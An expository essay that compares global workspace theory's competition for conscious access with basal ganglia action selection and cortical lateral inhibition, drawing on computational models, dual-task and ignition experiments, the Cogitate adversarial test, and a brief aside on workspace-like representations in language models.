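# Basal Ganglia Selection and Cortical Lateral Inhibition: Competition Without Conscious Access

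## What competition for conscious access is

Global workspace theory is an account of how a few things become conscious at any moment while most of the brain's work stays unconscious. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel. A content, such as a face, a word or a remembered errand, becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a small shared store that the other systems can all draw on.

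The theory therefore ties consciousness to a competition with a winner. But the brain has many such competitions, and researchers do not usually connect most of them with consciousness. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select which of several possible actions goes ahead. Neighbouring nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, suppress one another. How these competitions might differ from the one in the theory depends on what the theory requires of that competition.

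### Specialised systems and a shared store

*Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2021 overview, traces the idea to the research groups of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. In their work, a global workspace was a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could cooperate on a problem. Baars wanted to know how a single, narrow stream of consciousness could arise from a mostly unconscious nervous system that works in parallel and has enormous capacity. The computing architecture offered an answer because it combined many specialised programs with one small shared memory.

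Baars's answer, as Dehaene (2026) summarizes it in a lecture at the Collège de France, is that at any moment only one coalition of processors sends its output to the workspace, which broadcasts that output to all the others. This combines claims about entry (a coalition gets in), capacity (only one does at a time), and broadcast (many different systems receive the selected content and can each use it). These claims are separable, since a system could admit one coalition at a time but deliver its output to a single recipient, or deliver every output to every system with no entry stage.

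*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001) starts from the observation that a considerable amount of processing is possible without consciousness. It then lists kinds of task that do seem to require it: holding information for some time, combining operations in a new way, and starting an intentional action unprompted. A workspace would help with the second of these, because a new combination needs the output of one system to reach another that is not already set up to receive it.

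The theory directly addresses only one of several senses of "conscious". Dehaene and Changeux (2011) distinguish the state of being conscious, which varies from coma to full wakefulness, from being conscious *of* something, such as a red light. Conscious access belongs to the second sense and means that a content is available for report, reasoning and the flexible control of action. Researchers can study it by observing what people can do. Subjective experience, what it is like to see the red light, is a separate sense. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, study experience and treat the brain activity involved in reporting it as a confound.

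Some workspace theorists hold that an explanation of access leaves nothing about consciousness unexplained. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, argue that entry into the workspace is what we call being conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less", and they expect whatever still seems unexplained to disappear as the mechanisms become clear. This is a philosophical conjecture that the experiments described below do not settle. Someone who rejects it can still ask why one competition yields access and another does not.

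### How the neuronal version works

A neuron that fires can excite the cells it contacts, making them more likely to fire, or inhibit them, making them less likely to fire. In lateral inhibition, cells at the same stage of processing, usually neighbours, suppress one another. If the suppression is strong enough, the result is winner-take-all, where the strongest candidate stays active and the others fall silent. Disinhibition takes two steps. Suppose cell B fires constantly and so suppresses cell C. If cell A now inhibits B, C becomes free to fire. A has not excited C or given it any information to process, so what C then does depends on its other inputs. The basal ganglia release actions in this way.

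*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) presents a neuronal version of Baars's scheme with two populations. The first consists of specialised processors, from early visual areas up to areas that extract meaning, each with mostly local wiring. The second is the workspace, which consists of cortical neurons with long-range excitatory axons (output fibres). These neurons are present in many areas but are most plentiful in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, and in the inferior parietal cortex, further back. No single area sits at the top. The workspace exchanges signals with circuits for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. The model places the basal ganglia among these circuits, outside the workspace. It groups them with the motor circuits, and groups one part,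 the ventral striatum, with the evaluative ones.

Entry depends on connections that run from the workspace back down to the processors. In the computer simulation, the activity of an excitatory unit is

sigmoid(A × F(D))

where A is the weighted sum of the unit's ordinary inputs, D is the weighted sum of the signals descending from above, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. F(0) equals 1, so a unit without descending signals simply processes its input. As D grows, F climbs towards 2; as D becomes strongly negative, F falls towards 0. The workspace can therefore nearly double the drive of one processor and nearly cancel that of another, and so it has a hand in choosing its own next content.

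The workspace's wiring limits its capacity. Its neurons are so thoroughly interconnected that a pattern of activity spreads suddenly and takes over the workspace, while inhibition suppresses the remaining workspace neurons, so only one such pattern can be active at a time. Several representations can coexist in the processors, whose connections are local. A pattern that has taken over can outlast the stimulus that started it, until a bad outcome or a lapse of attention lets another replace it. *Apophatic science* quotes Dehaene's description of the conscious representation as the one that "wins the competition for access to this mental arena".

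The simulation learned the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour. Naming the ink is harder than reading the word. The network had four input units for words, four for ink colours and four for the spoken names, with stronger connections from words to names than from colours to names. When the task was to read the word, the word's name became active faster and more strongly than the ink colour's name, and lateral inhibition quickly suppressed the ink colour's name, so the task did not require the workspace.

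Dehaene and colleagues introduced the ink-naming task without warning after trial 20 of a 200-trial run, and the network made errors because it kept reading the words. Each error raised a vigilance signal by half its remaining distance to the maximum and weakened the connections that held the current workspace pattern together, while each success lowered the signal by a tenth. For about 30 trials, workspace activity shifted from one pattern to another. It then settled on a pattern that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units, and the network named the ink correctly. With further practice, the direct connections from colours to names grew stronger and workspace activity faded.

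This small network contains two competitions, and in both, inhibition silences the loser. In the first, rival names suppress one another without involving the workspace. In the second, rival workspace patterns exclude one another, and the theory relies on this exclusion to explain why we attend to one thing at a time. Inhibition therefore cannot be what marks a competition as unconscious. Winner-take-all selection cannot mark it either, because it describes the workspace at least as well as it describes the naming units.

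However, a person who reads a word aloud is normally conscious of the word. The simulation shows only that the contest between the two names can finish without the workspace. The person may still be aware of what went into the contest and what came out of it. Dehaene and colleagues' model covers mental effort, and they did not offer it as a full description of a conscious workspace.

### Two targets, one entrance

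A simulation shows that a mechanism could work, but experiments are needed to test whether brains admit only one content to consciousness at a time. The obvious experiment is to present two stimuli in quick succession. If brains have this limit, the second stimulus should reach consciousness late or not at all.

A stimulus that loses the competition is sometimes missed and sometimes only delayed. In the classic experiment on missed stimuli, which Raymond and colleagues reported in 1992, people watch a rapid stream of items in one place on a screen and afterwards name the targets, such as the digits in a stream of letters. They often miss the second target when it follows the first within about half a second, an effect called the attentional blink, although they tend to catch it if it comes immediately after the first. When people must instead respond quickly to two stimuli in turn, the second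 response is slower the closer together the stimuli come. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, produced both effects with the same stimuli. Participants heard a tone of 1000 or 1100 hertz and pressed a button to report its pitch. They then pressed another button to report whether a Y or a Z had appeared in a stream of letters that changed every 100 milliseconds. The target letter came 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds after the tone. Participants responded to both targets on some trials but gave no response to the letter on others, which the researchers counted as blinked.

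At the shortest intervals, the letter had to wait for a process that the tone was occupying. Between intervals of 200 and 100 milliseconds, presenting the letter one millisecond earlier added about one millisecond to the response time to it (slope −1.03), so the response came no sooner. Response times to the tone and the letter were also correlated, at 0.62 for an interval of 100 milliseconds but only 0.18 for 900. Slow responses to the tone went with more missed letters, except at the longest interval.

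Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields suggested which stage of processing is delayed. Responses to the letter at about 270 and 350 milliseconds were timed to its appearance, however busy the person was with the tone. Later responses, at about 430 and 550 milliseconds and with a large contribution from frontal cortex, arrived late when the letter had to wait. On blinked trials these later responses shrank sharply, while the earlier ones did not differ reliably from those on trials where people saw the letter. Missed letters also evoked some activity that distractors did not, so the brain had apparently distinguished the target from the rest of the stream even though the person could not report it.

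This is probably the most direct evidence for competition at entry, because a tone and a letter compete little within the sensory systems themselves. However, the magnetic recordings come from ten people, whom Marti and colleagues chose partly because they showed a clear blink. The task also required fast button presses, so the bottleneck could lie in choosing a response as much as in becoming aware of a stimulus. Marti and colleagues link the two by explicitly assuming that the serial stage of a task is the one available to conscious access. The blink may also not be a single phenomenon, since *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* reports that it affects detecting a target and telling targets apart through separable neural processes.

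### All or nothing

A queue alone does not show how a content enters the workspace. The neuronal theory claims that entry is marked by ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying, all-or-none change in activity. The same stimulus at the edge of perception should therefore sometimes ignite the workspace and sometimes fail to, with little in between.

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, tested this with sounds. Twenty people listened to continuous noise that sometimes contained a short vowel, while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The vowel had one of five loudness levels around the threshold of hearing, with 160 trials at each level. In one session, participants named the vowel and rated its audibility on a sliding scale.

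Earlier studies had often looked at average activity and found that it rises steeply near threshold. Sergent and colleagues point out that a response that grows steeply but smoothly can produce the same average curve as one that jumps between two states, but the two differ in how much they vary from trial to trial. If a threshold sound evokes a high response on half the trials and a low one on the other half, variability should peak at threshold and be lower for sounds that are clearly audible or clearly inaudible, whereas a smooth response gives no such peak.

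The peak appeared from about 250 milliseconds after the sound. Before then, a smooth model described the responses best. For most of the period between 250 and 700 milliseconds, the two-state model fit best, with a probability above 95 per cent. The listeners' ratings at threshold also fell into two clusters, one at zero and one above the middle of the scale. Sergent and colleagues used the two-state model to sort individual trials into high and low without the listeners' answers, and this predicted fairly well which sounds listeners reported hearing.

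The two-state pattern remained when the same people had no task on the sounds and did unrelated puzzles and visual tasks, though it shifted towards slightly louder sounds. This session tested whether the two peaks came from the decision, since saying "heard" or "not heard" is itself a two-way choice. Occasionally a question on the screen asked what was on their mind, and brain activity after the preceding sound predicted whether they would answer "the sound". The P300, a late wave in the scalp recording that workspace theorists had treated as a signature of access, disappeared in this session. Sergent and colleagues now attribute it to decision-making.

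They also revise the theory. They suggest that without a task, a sound enters a "global playground", a network that shares and holds it for a few hundred milliseconds for no particular purpose, and that this network becomes a full workspace only when there is something to do. The network's extent is uncertain, since its apparent frontal activity could be temporal lobe activity that the reconstruction misplaced. The experiment is good evidence that entry is abrupt, but each trial contained one sound in noise and no rival target, so it leaves open whether one content keeps another out. The case for that still rests on dual-task work such as that of Marti and colleagues.

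### The 2025 adversarial test

The Cogitate consortium ran the most demanding test of global neuronal workspace theory so far. Its members included advocates of that theory, advocates of the rival integrated information theory and researchers committed to neither, and they agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 participants: 120 in a functional MRI scanner, 102 with magnetic recording and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. All looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, in three orientations, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

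The workspace theory made three main predictions. Prefrontal cortex should represent what people see, whether or not it matters for their task. It should ignite briefly when a picture appears and again when the picture vanishes, because the blank screen that follows is new content. It should also synchronise with the visual areas that specialise in the kind of thing shown.

The results on content were mixed. A pattern classifier could tell faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy using electrodes in prefrontal cortex, compared with more than 95 per cent in posterior cortex. Participants clearly saw a particular face turned a particular way, but the classifier found no sign in prefrontal cortex of which face or object they were looking at. It detected orientation there only in the magnetic recordings, with 35 per cent accuracy, where chance is 33 per cent, and even that could be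 signal leaking from areas further back.

The workspace theory did worse on timing. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses at onset and offset. Low sensitivity probably doesn't explain this, since the same analysis found such pairs in visual areas. The synchrony measure chosen in advance supported neither theory, but an exploratory measure found links between prefrontal and visual areas in the time window that the workspace theory predicts. The sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicts within posterior cortex did not appear.

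In *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, workspace theorists reply that ignition did occur at onset, even for pictures irrelevant to the task, and that an experiment with only visible stimuli cannot test the theory's central contrast between conscious and non-conscious processing. The second point is fair, but it does not explain why the prefrontal response was missing at offset, when the content of experience changed. Stockart and colleagues, reviewing recordings from inside the human skull, find no consensus even on whether prefrontal regions belong among the neural correlates of consciousness. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to extend the testing of both theories to monkeys and mice.

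The Cogitate participants saw one picture at a time, so there was little competition for access. The results instead challenge the theory's account of broadcast. If prefrontal cortex receives the category "face" but not the face's identity or orientation, then either much of the content travels by another route, or the winning content carries less detail than the theory has claimed.

### The same puzzle in language models

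Researchers have recently begun to ask about competition for a workspace in machines as well. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary on a 2026 finding by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who reported a workspace-like set of internal representations, the J-space, in the language model Claude. Language models also contain many simpler kinds of selection and suppression, and comparing these with the brain's requires some knowledge of a model's main parts.

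A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. A typical layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a feedforward block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Each attention head gives some positions more weight than others. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Suppression in a transformer is done by arithmetic rather than by firing neurons. For instance, a component can add numbers that cancel what an earlier one wrote.

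### Five questions

Competition is widespread, but conscious access is rare if the theory is right. The theory describes competition for access in terms of rivals, inhibition and a single winner, which also fit many circuits that nobody considers a workspace. Something else must therefore distinguish competition for conscious access from other competition. Five questions help identify it in a brain circuit or a transformer.

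1. **What competes?** In the workspace the rivals can be contents of quite different kinds, such as a tone and a letter. In other circuits they may be possible movements, or neighbouring cells that respond to neighbouring points of light.

2. **Is the winner a content or a permission?** A permission signal lets a process go ahead without carrying the content that the process works on, as when cell A frees cell C by silencing B. The workspace model has something similar in its descending signals, which turn processors up or down. So the mere presence of a gate decides little, and one has to look at what the winner itself passes on.

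3. **Who receives it?** Broadcast requires many recipients of different kinds. This is harder to judge than it sounds, since in a transformer every later layer reads from the residual stream, and by that standard nearly everything in the model would count as broadcast.

4. **Can they use it flexibly?** A person who has heard a vowel can name it, remember it, press either of two buttons for it or ignore it. A recipient that does the same thing every time the signal arrives has been triggered, which is a good deal less.

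5. **Does the competition run without awareness?** Here the evidence has to come from people who cannot report the contest or its outcome, or from contests that proceed in the same way whether people notice them or not. The answer can show that a competition falls outside conscious access. It cannot explain why, because the lack of awareness is the very thing that needs explaining, and any explanation has to come from what competes, what wins, and what the recipients can do with it.

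## How the basal ganglia choose an action

An animal has many brain systems that can start a movement but only one body to move. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this a selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems compete for a resource they cannot share. They propose that the basal ganglia evolved to solve it, first for movement and later, in mammals, perhaps also for attention and memory. This description could also fit the workspace, where contents compete for a store that holds one at a time, so any difference must lie in how the basal ganglia settle the competition and what they send out afterwards.

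### The case for a central selector

Redgrave and colleagues imagine an animal that can feed, drink or flee, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, which is how strongly it competes for control of the muscles. The salience of feeding depends on external conditions, such as food in view, and internal ones, such as low energy reserves. Some behaviours, such as fleeing, also need extra weight so that even a faint sign of a predator can interrupt a meal.

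A selector that always picked the action with the highest salience would not work well. Eating makes an animal less hungry, so if its hunger and thirst were nearly equal, it would switch between food and water every few mouthfuls, which is known as dithering. A selector can prevent this by giving the current winner extra support, so that a rival has to beat it by a margin. It should also settle close contests quickly and keep the losing behaviours from interfering with the winner's movements.

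Mutual inhibition among the competitors could do much of this selection, since it can make the contest winner-take-all. But each of n competitors then needs a link to every other, or n(n − 1) links in total. If the competitors instead connect to a central switch, each needs one link to the switch and one back, or 2n in total. With three competitors, both designs need six links. With ten, mutual inhibition needs 90 and the switch 20; with a hundred, the numbers are 9,900 and 200. Redgrave and colleagues argue that evolution should favour the design with fewer links when the competitors lie far apart in the brain. They add that a separate switch can improve without disturbing the systems it serves.

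The count leaves out the wiring needed to compare bids inside the switch. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that mutual inhibition makes this comparison within the basal ganglia, where the competitors are close together, although in 1999 nobody had identified the connections responsible. The switch therefore reduces long-distance wiring. This is also an argument about good design, which brains need not follow. Redgrave and colleagues rest much of their case on the anatomy, and they do not claim that all selection happens in the basal ganglia.

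### The circuit, step by step

The main parts of the basal ganglia are the striatum, the subthalamic nucleus, the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra. Suppose part of the cortex is preparing a reach for a cup.

1. The cortex sends the command to the brain's movement centres directly. Branches of many such fibres also excite the striatum, the largest input structure of the basal ganglia. Most striatal cells are inactive at any moment and need a lot of simultaneous input before they fire, so weak bids tend to stop here.
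2. Active striatal cells inhibit neurons in the output nuclei, which are the internal segment of the globus pallidus and a part of the substantia nigra called the pars reticulata. These output neurons fire constantly when nothing inhibits them.
3. The output neurons inhibit cells in the brainstem's movement centres and in the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex. When the striatum quiets the output neurons for reaching, the cells they were holding back become free to respond to the command. This is the disinhibition described earlier, with the striatum as cell A and the output nuclei as cell B.
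4. The cortex also excites the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output nuclei diffusely and so strengthens the inhibition of many actions at once. This signal arrives before the more focused one from the striatum. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that it briefly interrupts whatever the animal is doing, which makes it easier to switch to something else.

A second population of striatal cells has the opposite effect. These cells inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus then excites the output nuclei more, so they suppress actions more strongly.

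Dopamine makes the striatal cells that release actions more responsive and the cells that suppress actions less responsive, so a higher background level of dopamine weakens the output nuclei's inhibition of their targets. Dopamine neurons also fire in short bursts when something unexpectedly good happens. If a light reliably comes before a reward, the burst gradually moves from the reward to the light. Many researchers regard these bursts as a teaching signal that changes how strongly actions compete in the future.

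The circuit repeats many times in parallel. Different parts of the cortex send fibres through separate territories of the basal ganglia, and much of the output returns through the thalamus to the cortical area where the loop began. One territory deals with motivation, another with planning and another with movement. Within the movement territory, different patches serve the limbs, mouth and eyes, so a person can talk while walking. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the territories might form a hierarchy, in which one selects eating, another selects fetching food and a third selects which limb to use. Some connections cross between the loops, which would allow a choice in one to influence the next.

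Other loops bypass the cortex. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues, 2023) describes those of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head. In rats, one side of the colliculus covers the upper visual field, where predators tend to appear, and triggers escape. The other side covers the lower field, where food is more likely, and triggers approach. The two sides send signals to the striatum largely through different parts of the thalamus. According to Coizet and colleagues, the basal ganglia had more or less their present form before the cortex evolved. Rats without a cortex still feed, groom and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. At least some of the competition can therefore run without the cortex, where the neuronal theory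 places the workspace.

### A model of the competition

In 2001 Kevin Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave turned this anatomy into a mathematical model. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* represents each candidate action by one number, its salience, and treats selection as finding the highest salience. Because the output of the basal ganglia is inhibitory, the action with the highest salience should have the smallest output. The model divides the circuit into two pathways. In the selection pathway, focused inhibition from the striatum opposes diffuse excitation from the subthalamic nucleus. The control pathway, which runs through the external globus pallidus, regulates the selection pathway.

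Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, used an extended version in which the net input to the output neurons for action i is

0.9 × ΣSTN − D1_i − 0.3 × GP_i

ΣSTN is the activity of the subthalamic nucleus summed over all actions. It is the same for every action, so a signal for any one action helps suppress all of them. D1_i is the activity of the striatal cells that can release action i, and GP_i is the activity of the external globus pallidus for that action. An action is released only if its own striatal cells are active enough to outweigh ΣSTN.

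A simpler formula shows the arithmetic. It is a simplification with convenient weights, and it leaves out the globus pallidus, feedback and time:

y_i = max(0, 0.1 + 0.5·Σs − 1.1·s_i)

Here s_i is the salience of action i, Σs is the sum of all saliences, and y_i is the inhibition that the output nuclei exert on action i. With no bids, y_i is 0.1 for every action. An action goes ahead only when its y_i falls below 0.1.

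| Saliences | Inhibition on each action | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.48 | the first |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.58 | none |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.14, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | none |

In the top row, the saliences add up to 1.2, which adds 0.6 to the inhibition on every action. The first action's salience subtracts 0.66 from its own inhibition, so it goes ahead. Raising the second action's salience to 0.6 increases the shared inhibition and blocks the first action, even though the first action's salience has not changed.

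The bottom row shows a weakness of the simple formula: an action with a salience of 0.6 has no serious rival, yet it stays blocked because four weak bids add up. The control pathway in the full model corrects for this by adjusting the diffuse excitation to the number of competitors. *The basal ganglia viewed as an action selection device* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 1998) showed the effect in an early simulation. An action with a salience of 0.6 went ahead, a later bid of 0.5 failed to displace it, and a bid of 0.8 then took over. When the link from the external globus pallidus to the subthalamic nucleus was cut, the bid of 0.5 increased the inhibition on the stronger action, and winning actions were no longer properly released from inhibition. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 2001) also found that the model's output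 matched recordings from the corresponding parts of real basal ganglia. A later extension of the model by Suryanarayana, Hellgren Kotaleski and colleagues (2018) gave the external globus pallidus a still larger role as a control hub.

The simple formula can also imitate changes in dopamine. If more dopamine raises the weight on an action's own salience from 1.1 to 1.3, the tie in the middle row releases both actions at once. If less dopamine lowers the weight to 0.9, even the clear winner in the top row stays blocked, though it would go ahead if its salience rose to 0.9. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, saw similar effects in their robot. Low simulated dopamine slowed the robot and eventually kept it from starting to move, and stronger salience partly restored its movement. With high simulated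 dopamine, fragments of losing actions mixed into its movements. Animals with very little dopamine in the striatum also have trouble starting to move, though very striking stimuli can sometimes get them moving.

Close contests are less clear-cut in the full model than in the simple formula. In 2006 Prescott and colleagues simulated 10,000 contests between two actions, covering the whole range of saliences. In 79 per cent of them, one action was fully released and the other stayed blocked. In another 17 per cent, including contests between strong, evenly matched bids, neither action was more than partly released. At intermediate saliences, the current winner stayed selected until its rival was substantially stronger, and this persistence prevents dithering.

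The robot then had to forage by collecting small cylinders and carrying them to a lit corner. Its selections were clean on 84 per cent of time steps. However, Prescott and colleagues tuned the saliences by hand while watching the robot. The experiment shows that this circuit can choose well when it receives sensible saliences, but it doesn't explain how a brain produces them.

### Permission or content

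The robot makes it easy to see what passes through the selector. Each of its five behaviours, such as seeking a cylinder or following a wall, calculates nine numbers that specify wheel speeds and the positions of the arm and gripper. The model of the basal ganglia never receives these numbers. It receives one salience for each behaviour and returns one inhibitory signal for each, which the robot converts into a gate:

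gate_i = 1 − y_i / y_rest

y_rest is the output when there are no bids, and the gate stays between 0 and 1. The robot multiplies each behaviour's nine numbers by that behaviour's gate and adds up the results. Bids for action therefore compete, and the output is a permission signal, because the details of the movement reach the motors by another route.

Prescott and colleagues built the robot this way, so it doesn't show whether brains separate the two. Redgrave and colleagues describe better evidence from an experiment on rats. Researchers injected the substantia nigra with muscimol, a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The drug silenced the output neurons there, which permanently released the superior colliculus from their inhibition. The rats could no longer hold back from turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, if possible, biting it, and they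 did not get used to repeated touches. Yet they had no difficulty locating the object or coordinating head and mouth, so the silenced neurons could not have been supplying the target's position or the order of the movements.

This is strong evidence for the permission account, at least for orienting and biting, which the brainstem can organise by itself. Learned skills may depend on the basal ganglia for more than permission. Redgrave and colleagues leave open how practice turns separate movements into a single sequence, and whether that happens in the basal ganglia.

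The gate carries some information. Someone who could see only the robot's five gates would know when it was picking up a cylinder, but not where the cylinder was or how fast the wheels should turn. A half-open gate slows the movement, and in the robot the return signal from the thalamus also starts the clock that times each stage of a pick-up. A permission signal can therefore affect which action happens, when it starts and how vigorous it is. It still differs from content because the recipient cannot use it to recover the details that the action requires.

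The output nuclei also send branching fibres to the thalamus, the superior colliculus and large areas of the lower brainstem. Some fibres from the substantia nigra reach both the colliculus and a centre that controls the mouth, so one release from inhibition may free the head and the mouth together. But this is not broadcast, because the recipients get only more or less inhibition. In the rats, the release only let the movement happen. The colliculus could then direct the head to many different places, using information about location from the whiskers.

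### A choice shared with the cortex

In people with Parkinson's disease, surgery that destroys or disrupts part of the basal ganglia's output nuclei improves movement and has little effect on thinking. This is puzzling if the basal ganglia are the brain's central selector, because losing their output should then make choosing very difficult. Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2019), in *A Computational Model of Dual Competition*, explain the finding with a model in which options also compete within the cortex. Cortical cells excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away, while the loops through the basal ganglia favour one option over another. Either competition can produce a choice without the other, although the cortex is generally slower by itself. The choice is faster than either could produce alone when both favour the same option, and slower when they favour different ones.

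Learning also affects the two competitions differently. Connections from the cortex to the striatum change according to whether a choice brings more or less reward than expected, while connections within the cortex strengthen whenever cells are active together, with or without a reward. If an animal's basal ganglia keep selecting the better option, the repetition therefore gradually trains its cortex to select that option out of habit.

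Topalidou and colleagues tested one consequence in two monkeys. The monkeys chose between two symbols, one of which brought water on 75 per cent of trials and the other on 25 per cent. On the first day, muscimol silenced the internal globus pallidus on both sides of the brain. The monkeys picked the better symbol 43 per cent of the time at the start of the session and 49 per cent at the end, so they appeared to learn nothing. The next day, after a harmless saline injection, they picked it 67 per cent of the time in the first ten trials, reliably better than they had started with new symbols in a control session. The simulation behaved in the same way, with 72 per cent correct at the start of the second day.

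So the monkeys had learned the symbols' values even though the output that would have let them act on those values was silenced. Topalidou and colleagues conclude that the striatum was learning all along. The simulation supports this, although they could not observe the values inside the monkeys' brains. The first day's results also fit the permission account, because silencing the output nuclei removes the brake from both options and leaves the cortex to choose between two symbols whose values it has not learned.

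All this weakens the claim that the basal ganglia are *the* selector. They seem to matter most when an animal must choose based on recent rewards, and less once the choice has become a habit. This is compatible with Redgrave and colleagues' argument about wiring, since they expected selection to occur elsewhere too, but it makes it harder to say where the competition ends. In Topalidou and colleagues' model, the choice is final when activity in the motor cortex crosses a threshold, whichever competition caused this.

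### Selection beyond movement

The cortex sends the basal ganglia signals about much more than movement, so Redgrave and colleagues suspected that the basal ganglia also select among competing uses of attention and memory. To test this, a study has to separate attending to a place from preparing to move towards it. Arcizet and Krauzlis (2018) did this with two monkeys in *Covert spatial selection in primate basal ganglia*. Each monkey held down a joystick and kept its eyes on the centre of a screen. A ring appeared briefly on one side, and then a patch of moving dots appeared on each side. The monkey had to release the joystick if the dots on the ring's side changed direction and ignore any change on the other side. The movement was the same whichever side the ring had marked.

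Arcizet and Krauzlis recorded from 227 neurons in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, while monkeys watched for changes in a patch of dots on one side and ignored a patch on the other. The monkeys caught a little over 60 per cent of the relevant changes and responded to only 5 to 8 per cent of the irrelevant ones, so they were clearly attending to one side. Of the 70 neurons whose activity peaked after the dots appeared, 29 responded differently depending on which side the monkey was attending to, although the dots were the same. When the researchers removed the patch to be ignored, 27 of the 70 lost a preference they had shown with both patches present. Many of these neurons therefore favoured one side only when there was something to ignore on the other, as one would expect if the two sides were competing.

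The recordings do not show that the caudate nucleus directs attention. Redgrave and colleagues had warned against this kind of inference, because anything that affects the strength of a bid should also affect striatal activity. A striatal cell may respond to a place simply because it matters to the choice of action. The caudate is also on the input side of the circuit, so the experiment does not show whether the output is permissive.

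*Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics* (Ging-Jehli, Cavanagh and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from the output side of the basal ganglia in 14 patients with Parkinson's disease and three with dystonia, a disorder of muscle control. The patients had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus. They judged whether moving dots were drifting left or right. Some displays were noisy, which made the direction hard to see. In others, the direction was close to the dividing line between left and right, which created a conflict between the two responses.

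Ging-Jehli and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary that falls over time. When the motion was clear but the responses conflicted, the boundary fell more slowly if slow rhythms in the subthalamic nucleus were stronger, which gave the patients more time to decide. When there was little conflict, the boundary fell earlier if those rhythms were stronger. In every condition, the boundary fell later when slow rhythms were stronger in the internal globus pallidus, one of the output nuclei.

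An output signal that delays all decisions in the same way is what one would expect if the signal gives permission to act. But the analysis only tested whether the rhythms affected the boundary, so it could not have detected any information about left and right. The patients were also few and had diseases that affect movement, although 25 healthy students behaved similarly on a version of the task. Since the patients answered by choosing between two responses, the study concerns how people decide on an action more than what they perceive.

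In *Competing neural representations of choice shape evidence accumulation in humans*, Bond, Rasero and colleagues (2023) found that competition between options can also slow the accumulation of evidence. They simulated the loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia in a task where the better of two options kept changing. After each change, the two options competed more closely and evidence accumulated more slowly. Brain scans of people doing a similar task showed the same relationship. Bond and colleagues caution that their model and the Gurney-Prescott-Redgrave model both assume strictly separate channels for each action, which may not match the real circuit.

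### Gates on working memory

Working memory holds information for a short time while a person uses it. In a model that Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank published in 2006, the prefrontal cortex holds the information and the basal ganglia control when it changes. This control is useful in the model's task, in which a person watches a stream of digits and letters. The person must respond whenever an X follows an A if the last digit was a 1, or whenever a Y follows a B if the last digit was a 2. The person must therefore remember the digit while the letters keep changing.

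O'Reilly and Frank's model divides the prefrontal cortex into groups of cells, each with its own channel through the basal ganglia. When a 1 appears, the striatum releases one group, which takes in the digit. The channel then closes, and the group keeps the 1 active while the letters are shown. An A opens a different channel and enters a different group. The model learns which items are worth storing from signals based on dopamine. Later versions add a second set of gates that determine which stored item influences behaviour at a given moment.

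The output of the basal ganglia permits a digit to be stored, just as it permits a movement. The digit itself comes from the cortex, so the same release would store a 2 as readily as a 1. If one group of cells always holds digits, opening its channel reveals that a digit is being stored, but not which one.

Releasing a bite produces a movement, whereas releasing a group of prefrontal cells lets a content into a store that many other systems can draw on, which comes very close to conscious access in the functional sense. If the model is right, the basal ganglia could help determine which contents gain access without ever holding or broadcasting one. Their competition would then be a stage in the competition for access. Dehaene and colleagues' 1998 simulation instead gave a similar role to signals descending from the workspace itself.

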